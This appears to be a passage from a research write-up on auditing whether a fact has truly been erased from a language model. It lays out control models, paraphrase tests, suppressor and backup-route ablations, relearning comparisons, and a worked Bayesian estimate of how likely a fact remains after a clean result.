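The researcher first needs a control in which the fact was never stored. For planted facts, this can be a second model trained on the same text with those facts left out. For an ordinary fact in a large model, retraining is usually too expensive, and the best substitute may be a set of invented facts of the same form. If a test "recovers" an invented fact, the answer came from the test itself. This substitute is imperfect because the model has stored other information about a real country such as France but none about an invented one.

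The tests then run in order of increasing effort. If one recovers the fact and the control does no better than guessing, the removal has failed and the remaining tests are unnecessary.

1. **Test other formats and paraphrases.** The prompts should include wordings and formats that the removal did not use, with and without written reasoning, because Elhelo and colleagues found largely separate components for different formats. The researcher should record the probability of the right answer as well as the top answer.
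2. **Remove or restore suspected suppressors.** Good candidates are components that lower the right answer's score more in the treated model than in the original. Removing them gives the clearer result, because a component that is gone can't supply the answer. If the treatment itself deleted weights, putting them back may simply put the fact back. In that case, the researcher should restore only their average effect on prompts about other subjects.
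3. **Search for backups under several ablation rules.** In the original model, the researcher looks for as many separate sufficient sets as possible, using zero, mean and resample ablation, since one rule can break a route that another leaves working. Each set then receives its weights from the treated model while the other known sets are ablated. If the answer still appears, the treatment missed that route.
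4. **Relearn against the control.** The treated model and the control train on the same text, which must not contain the target answers. The comparison should cover several random seeds and should include the models' general performance, so that damage doesn't pass for erasure.
5. **State the remaining uncertainty.** The report should give the upper limit on the leak rate, the collection of prompts it applies to, the routes and rules that the search covered, and an estimate of how often the search misses a fact that is still there.

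Planted facts can supply that last estimate. The researcher suppresses some of them without changing the weights that store them, runs the whole procedure, and records the share s that it recovers. If q is the probability, before testing, that the treatment left the fact in place, and the procedure never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

probability that the fact remains = q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

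| Chance before testing (q) | Share of surviving facts found (s) | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 70% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 31% |

For methods that act on a finished model, the evidence from edits, concept vectors and relearning suggests starting with a high q. If a procedure that finds 70 per cent of surviving facts then found nothing, the fact would still more likely than not be in the weights. The value of s may also be too high, because planted facts can be easier to find than ordinary ones.
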